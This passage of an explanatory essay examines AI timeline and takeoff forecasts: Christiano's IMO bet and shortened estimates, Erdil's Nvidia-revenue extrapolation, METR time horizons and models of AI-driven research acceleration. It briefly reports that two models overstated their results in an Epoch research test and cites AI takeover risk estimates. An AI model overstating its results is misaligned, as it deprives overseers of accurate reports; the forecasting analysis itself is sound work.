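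He also said in advance how a win would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He treated these as separate forecasts that the same evidence could change. A gold medal would show that powerful AI was possible sooner, and would also suggest that the pace of takeoff depended more on engineering effort and what people chose to work on than on gradual increases in model size.

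In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved all but the hardest of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had said beforehand that gold without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest gave little new information about capabilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

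Yudkowsky therefore had the better forecast, but the bet tested little of their disagreement. Christiano had pointed out beforehand that few people had invested in automated theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His case for gradual progress was about fields where many firms compete for valuable improvements.

### Christiano's timelines shorten

In a 2023 interview, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, an array of solar collectors around a star. In March 2026 he wrote that AI progress was near the fast end of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021, at about the 90th percentile. That November, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel's introduction describes superintelligence as AI powerful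 enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

These forecasts are about different events, so their percentages do not form a single series, but the direction is clear. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited as evidence the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

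METR's investigators, who had unusually deep access to the company, estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the investigators saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speedup.

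The finding mattered to Christiano because his main short-term worry was the automation of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* explaining that automation rapidly raises both the amount and the quality of labour going into AI research. If that labour produces better AI, which then does more of the research, a doubled pace may increase further. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

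Christiano's general picture changed much less than his dates. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described in 2026 was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. But the new dates could conflict with Christiano's 2018 definition of slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. It could still count as slow if the factories, power plants and robots needed for such growth took several years to build, since output might double over those years before its first one-year doubling.

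Forecasters also disagreed about which of the two claims the METR finding supported. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who works on AI forecasting at Forethought, took the finding as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. The second step depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips.

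Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that an AI that outperforms every human AI researcher might still fall short of top experts in other fields, because developers would have to collect data from those fields. People with long timelines usually dispute this step from AI research to other fields, and METR had studied only the automation of AI research. On Tadepalli's reading, someone who already believed that progress would stall before it spread to other kinds of work had no reason to change their mind. The objection limits what METR's finding can prove, but it offers little evidence that such a stall will happen.

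### Short timelines to AGI, long timelines to a changed world

In February 2026, before the METR investigation, Cotra argued that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk was still about timelines, but timelines to a different event. A decade earlier, people had argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. By 2026, many who worried little about extinction expected AGI within ten years or even five. Cotra suspected they also expected that AI would then take a very long time to transform the physical world.

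Her measure, years of progress in physical technology per calendar year, distinguishes three views of what would happen once AI had automated scientists' intellectual work.

On the fast view, AI first improves its own software while physical technology barely changes. The resulting superintelligence then develops things like molecular nanotechnology in months or less. On the slow view, improving AI also requires automating the physical industries that supply it, including chips. The feedback loop still accelerates, but it takes years, and visible changes in the physical world appear before AI can do all of science. On the sceptical view, there is no takeoff. AI speeds up research modestly, or merely keeps it from slowing down as discoveries become harder to make.

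The consequences of AI depend on how much it speeds up technological progress. If technology advances ten years per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI is five years ahead in technology. At 400 years per calendar year, the same lead puts it 200 years ahead, and it could probably impose its will on every other country. By contrast, some sceptics expect AI to add perhaps half a percentage point to annual growth of 2%, which would make the economy about 13% larger after 25 years than it would be without AI.

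By the same argument, agreement on a date for "AGI" can be misleading, because a milder definition brings the date closer and makes the expected gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise distinguishes three waits: for a system with particular abilities, for an impact on the physical world, and for the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. On the fast view, that point could arrive while the physical world still looks much as it does today.

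Slow economic change is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence is far off. In his June 2026 forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave even odds that, once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it would take less than four years to clearly surpass the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. His median estimate for how long the earlier system would take to spread through those jobs was ten years, so he expected superhuman AI to arrive before employers had finished adopting the human-level kind.

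### Explosive growth at a later date

Some economics-minded dissenters reject the sceptical view entirely. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If growth is now 3% a year, it would rise to roughly 30%, doubling output in about two years and eight months.

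Their case rests largely on what happens when labour becomes something that people can manufacture. In a textbook model, output is

Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Investment can raise *K*, but nobody can build more human workers, and doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%. If AI can substitute for human labour in general, investment can raise *L* too, in the form of chips and robots. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and the extra output can pay for more of each. Some of the new workers can also do research, which raises *A*, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

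Erdil and Besiroglu added that the AI workforce could expand much faster than a human population, and that automating many jobs over a short period would itself cause a large jump in output. They then considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of aligning AI and the possibility that automation would be slow. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible once AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

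The condition "once AI could broadly replace human labour" leaves the date open. That same year, Erdil's median estimate was that AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. Explosive growth also does not require the sudden takeover by a single system that Yudkowsky feared. If growth climbed to 30% and stayed there for a few years before reaching 100%, it would meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

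By November 2026, Erdil's timeline had become much shorter but was still longer than Kokotajlo's. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this difference was not huge, and that in either case society needed a plan for a world that AI might transform.

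## Which trend to extrapolate: revenue or capability

Erdil suspected that most people who expect AGI within a few years are extrapolating a trend without saying which one. They see how much AI has improved in five years, judge that little further progress is needed, and conclude that AGI will arrive soon. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil pointed out that no benchmark measured how much remote work AI could do. Extrapolating labour's share of US income would put full automation a century or more away. People seemed instead to be extrapolating how impressive AI systems were, and nobody knows how impressive a system must become before it can do all remote work.

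He thought revenue was a better guide, and chose the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter, and it sells to large technology companies and data-centre owners as well as to AI developers. Extrapolating that revenue was the first of his three arguments for long timelines. The other two are that AI research needs more chips as well as more thinking, and that automating remote work will take a huge amount of computing. Both are mainly reasons not to expect the revenue trend to speed up suddenly.

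### Seven doublings

To extrapolate revenue, Erdil needed a revenue level that would indicate full automation of remote work, and he used the total wages paid for that work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and the economists Dingel and Neiman had estimated that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

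Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It would have to grow about 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings, to reach $20 trillion. Extrapolating exponentially, Erdil estimated that this would take seven to eight years. But since early 2023 the growth had looked more linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought far too pessimistic.

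His preferred forecast lies between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes *T* years and the growth rate falls by a fraction *s* with each one, then

length of the *n*th doubling = T / (1 − s)^(n−1)

With *T* = 1 and *s* = 0.3, the seven doublings take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 6.0 and 8.5 years, for a total of 26 years. The last doubling alone takes longer than the seven years that all of them would take without a slowdown. Erdil's median was 20 years, which the formula gives if the first doubling takes nine months.

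The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings | Years for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential growth) | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 15 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 26 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 52 | 21 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 | 64 |

Erdil wrote that his conclusion did not depend on the 30% figure, because any slowdown would make timelines multi-decade. The table does not support this claim. A fall of 10% per doubling adds only about three years, and the total reaches 20 years only when the fall is about 25% or more.

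His evidence for a large slowdown was the dot-com boom. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to about $800 billion. Growth then became about ten times slower, and by Erdil's count, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. One industry cannot show how sharply another will slow, but AI revenue growth would have to slow at some point. At $20 trillion, Nvidia's revenue alone would equal nearly a fifth of today's world output. Only a much larger economy could easily support that, and Erdil expects AI to produce one only after it has automated a lot of work.

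He did not rule out the faster path, and gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

### Wages and chip sales as measures of automation

The $20 trillion threshold is based on the assumption that when AI can do all remote work, Nvidia will collect about as much as remote workers earn now. It could collect much less, because competition tends to push the price of a machine's work down towards the cost of running the machine. For example, a firm pays far less for spreadsheet software than it once paid clerks to do the same sums. Nvidia also receives only part of what customers spend on AI, since developers, data-centre owners, power companies and rival chipmakers all take a share. If the right threshold were $2 trillion, four doublings would be enough, which would take four years at a constant rate and about seven with Erdil's 30% slowdown.

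However, people might buy far more office work if it became cheap, so total spending could rise even as the price of each task fell. Erdil also expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing as the human brains it replaces, which would keep it expensive. Still, a tenfold error in the threshold moves his date by almost two decades, and his essay gives little reason to think the estimate is more accurate than that.

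Chip sales are also an indirect measure of automation. When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the automation that results. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them later, but they may be wrong, in which case revenue would grow faster than automation and then collapse, as spending on internet equipment did around 2000. Revenue could also lag behind capability, because employers may take years to pay for what AI can already do.

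The same commenter argued that extrapolating any trend without a theory of what drives it is a blind guess. Another participant attributed part of the growth to chip factories switching capacity from other customers to AI companies. That switch can happen only once, and this participant expected the rapid growth to end between 2027 and 2033.

### Revenue since the forecast

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, the last one Erdil could have seen, Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The three extrapolations would have given these figures for that quarter, assuming one year for the first doubling in the two faster cases:

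| Path from January 2025 | Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear | $74 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | $113 billion |
| Exponential | $132 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue is almost exactly where the middle forecast would put it, and the linear trend has clearly broken. Revenue rose by nearly $20 billion from one quarter to the next, which is about $78 billion at an annual rate and almost four times the increase Erdil had observed.

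The growth rate fits his forecast less well than the level does. Year-on-year revenue growth rose from 62% in the quarter ending October 2025 to 103% a year later, whereas his forecast had it falling. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is as much as its revenue in the whole fiscal year from which the forecast started.

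Restarting the calculation from October 2026 therefore gives an earlier date. Annualised revenue of about $463 billion is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. If the next doubling takes a year and the 30% slowdown begins only then, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 14 years, around the end of 2040. In November 2026, Erdil gave a similar date, a median of 2040, for full automation, though he may have reached it by a different method.

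Nvidia does expect some slowdown. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year. At that rate, revenue would double in 15 months instead of 12, which is about a fifth slower. If growth slowed by another fifth with each doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion around 2038.

AI developers' revenue more directly measures how much AI work people are buying, and it has grown much faster. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In 2023 Erdil thought a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year by 2033, but within three years Anthropic was earning at more than twice that rate.

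Anthropic's growth did slow sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, so revenue that had been doubling in a little over two months now took more than five. This is a far steeper drop than Erdil assumed for Nvidia, although it is based on a single quarter that followed an exceptional one. If growth somehow continued at 47% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would still reach $20 trillion in less than four years. Erdil's choice of Nvidia over an AI developer therefore matters about as much as his assumption about the slowdown. Nvidia is the more cautious choice because it is larger and older, and small companies often grow at rates that no large one can sustain.

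### The capability trend

People with shorter timelines usually extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

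METR begins by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, with software scoring the results, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

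log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the trend again:

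| Models included | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 196-day doubling time since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the horizon must have doubled more slowly before 2024. The acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR uses, because the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. Either way, the horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

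Forecasters who followed the trend still guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and judged the forecast much too conservative. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

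Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 more doublings. That would take about 20 months at the recent pace and three years at the pace since 2019, so even the slower rate gives dates before 2030. But Erdil's question about the threshold applies here too. His own threshold may be off by a factor of ten, but there is no agreed threshold for what time horizon on software tasks would mean that AI can do all remote work.

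### What a time horizon leaves out

A horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a normal day's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it timed were seeing each task for the first time, as a new employee or a freelancer would. An engineer who already knows the code might finish the same work much faster, so an eight-hour horizon may cover less than eight hours of that engineer's work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

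The tasks also have clear instructions and results that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

Most employers need an agent to succeed more than half the time. METR reports that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so demanding more reliability should delay the dates without changing the slope. The 50% figure is an average, though, and an agent's odds vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would therefore help with only some tasks.

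Measurements of the newest systems are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that did not require difficulty for AI to rise steadily with the time people need. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Across METR's software tasks as a whole, human time still predicts difficulty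 well, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that much longer tasks might not follow the same pattern. METR had already found little relation in video understanding between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds.

Errors in the level of the time horizon matter less for forecasting than they may seem to. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 89 days, a shift of that size moves a forecast by only three and a half months.

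A difference in growth rates would matter much more, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is one. Naam compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal tasks. METR had not measured these horizons directly, so the comparison used estimates extrapolated from another index of AI capability. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every 89 days, a gap of 33 times would delay the dates by only about 15 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October 2026, and if growth rates differ, the delay keeps growing.

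Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's own figures also show fast improvement at lower reliability. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The internal data are good evidence that METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in a real job, but weaker evidence that real work is on a slower trend.

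METR has tried to close this gap by testing judgement directly. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models lag on such tasks partly because developers train them largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly for choosing a research direction.

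Other researchers are now testing remote work itself, which Erdil had said no benchmark did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general capability index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This kind of test has a clear threshold, which time horizons lack, but one research group's work is a small sample of all remote jobs, and a single round of results cannot show how fast the models are approaching the standard.

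## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

Erdil's revenue forecast would be much too slow if AI progress suddenly sped up, and the most likely cause of that would be AI doing AI research. In a November 2026 discussion on Patel's podcast, Erdil said his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano was over the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a developer has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from data that AI generates. Better AI uses the chips far more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before the gains run out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months.

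The scenario is fast because it needs no new hardware. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, but a company can run better software on its existing chips immediately. Erdil accepts a broader economic loop, in which extra output pays for more chips, data and research together. That loop starts only after AI has automated a lot of work, so it is no reason to expect full automation of remote work early.

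In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He described his own arguments against this as not very strong, and thought such a speedup about as likely as not if they failed. Together, these estimates imply that he gave the arguments about an 80% chance of holding.

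### The loop and the ratio r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the research feedback loop inside one AI company. Let *A* be the quality of the company's algorithms, on a scale where doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. Suppose an AI that can replace a human researcher needs computing capacity *c* when *A* is 1. If the company sets aside capacity *K* for these AIs, it can run *A*·*K*/*c* of them. A company running 10,000 could run 20,000 after doubling *A*, without buying more chips.

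The algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

Here *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. When φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

Suppose for now that research effort depends only on the number of AI researchers, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), and progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1. Epoch's researchers write the same condition as a ratio:

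r = λ / (1 − φ), with acceleration if r > 1

Over the long run, each doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of software quality. In the loop, each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is 2, doubling research effort doubles software quality twice, which quadruples the number of researchers. If *r* is 0.5, it produces only half a doubling, so each round of the loop adds less than the one before.

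The table shows ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, for a company whose first doubling takes a year. It sets φ at 0.5.

| λ | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 22 months | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |

A ratio just above 1 therefore gives only a mild acceleration, and ten years of progress in six months would require either a much higher *r* or a much shorter first doubling. Automation itself might shorten the first doubling, because a company that could suddenly run a large AI workforce would sharply increase its research effort before any feedback began. Davidson argues that if AI fully automates AI research, progress will become much faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

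Nobody has a firm estimate of *r*. Erdil and other Epoch researchers studied the question in 2024 and, according to Whitfill and Wu, found that *r* could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. Their condition also assumes that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of any other input, including compute for experiments.

### Automating the whole job

The loop begins only when AI can do all of a researcher's work. Erdil thinks people underrate how hard that is because they picture research as writing code and reasoning about results, and overlook the messy detail of a real workplace. He doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If he is right, the loop would begin only around the time AI could do most office jobs, so it could not make that happen sooner.

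Automating only part of the job might bring much smaller gains. Suppose a project takes ten days and every step is necessary. If AI instantly finishes five days' worth of steps, the project takes five days, a twofold gain. If AI finishes nine days' worth, the gain is tenfold, and the remaining day of human work prevents a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model in which this bottleneck is weaker because research tasks can partly replace one another. In the model, better AI does more research with each unit of compute and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because of the second effect, progress could be modest for a long time and then speed up sharply as the last human tasks disappear.

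OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. OpenAI warned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not grow as fast as its measures of agent use. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

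The company's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, but results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People therefore still have many slow steps to do, which supports Erdil's view of the job, though the doubling since March suggests that the human share is shrinking quickly.

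*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's direct test of the most creative part of AI research. A model must invent a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

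This is the clearest evidence that AI could not yet do a research project from start to finish, though it covers only one invention. The standard was also high, because a published method is a success picked from many attempts by many groups. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not match it either. A company with enough compute might not need its AI to match the best human ideas if the AI can test many mediocre ones.

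### When experiments run short

That last condition leads to the objection Erdil stresses most. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, which takes chips. If a company multiplied its researchers a thousandfold but kept the same chips for experiments, most of the new researchers might be left waiting for chips to test their ideas. Erdil expects shortages of experimental compute and real-world data to stop the loop.

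On the other side, more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. Researchers can choose more carefully which ideas to test, design each test to reveal more, or run small experiments and extrapolate. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu use it to combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into total research effort:

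R = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. At σ = 1, where this formula is undefined, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^γ·L^(1−γ).

Here *K* and *L* both start at 1 and have equal weights, and compute stays fixed while labour grows. If σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* rises, so *R* cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). If σ is 1 or more, *R* has no ceiling. The table gives the speed of research relative to the start, assuming no loss from duplicated work.

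| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.0 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The first column of results matters for reading the evidence because, with ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give nearly the same speed, even though the speedup is capped at 16 times for an elasticity of 0.8 and has no cap for 1. A tenfold speedup, which was Erdil's threshold, would take about 28 times the labour at an elasticity of 2, 100 times at 1, and more than 4,000 times at 0.8, while no amount of labour would achieve it at 0.5.

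The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of one quarter instead of one half, the ceiling would be 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 256 at 0.8. Duplicated work lowers the ceiling, and with λ at 0.5 a ceiling of 16 would fall to 4.

Bottlenecks also change the condition on *r*. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is greater than 1, the loop explodes if *r* exceeds 1, as before. When σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 with equal weights. When σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if φ is greater than 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Whitfill and Wu define an "explosion" as growth without limit. With a ceiling of 16, software progress could still run several times faster than now for a while, until the rising difficulty of finding ideas slowed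 it.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, according to Udinmwen. If a company has a fixed number of chips, it must divide them among running AI researchers, running their experiments and training the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these uses, along with human labour, as a separate place where the self-improvement loop could weaken.

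### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way AI companies had responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, a company that wants to keep its costs down should shift heavily towards compute, and if they are poor substitutes, it should shift only a little. In their model the relation is

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

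where *H* is the number of human staff, *w* their wage and *p* the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering parts of 2014 to 2024.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. But the calculation counts only total compute, and models have grown so much that a test close to full size in 2016 would be tiny today. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its main models. The cost of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, but companies have spent heavily on them anyway. This time the elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically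 indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

We cannot tell from the data which of the two versions is right. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, even though that number is what the second version is about. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. In addition, many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

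Whitfill and Wu's work narrows the disagreement to the practical question of how close to full size an experiment must be for its result to be useful. If a test at a thousandth of the size predicts the full-sized result, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. If it were better, the shortage of experiments would ease as AI improved, and a fixed elasticity would overstate the bottleneck.

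### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop in operation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted Christiano and others to shorten their timelines. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

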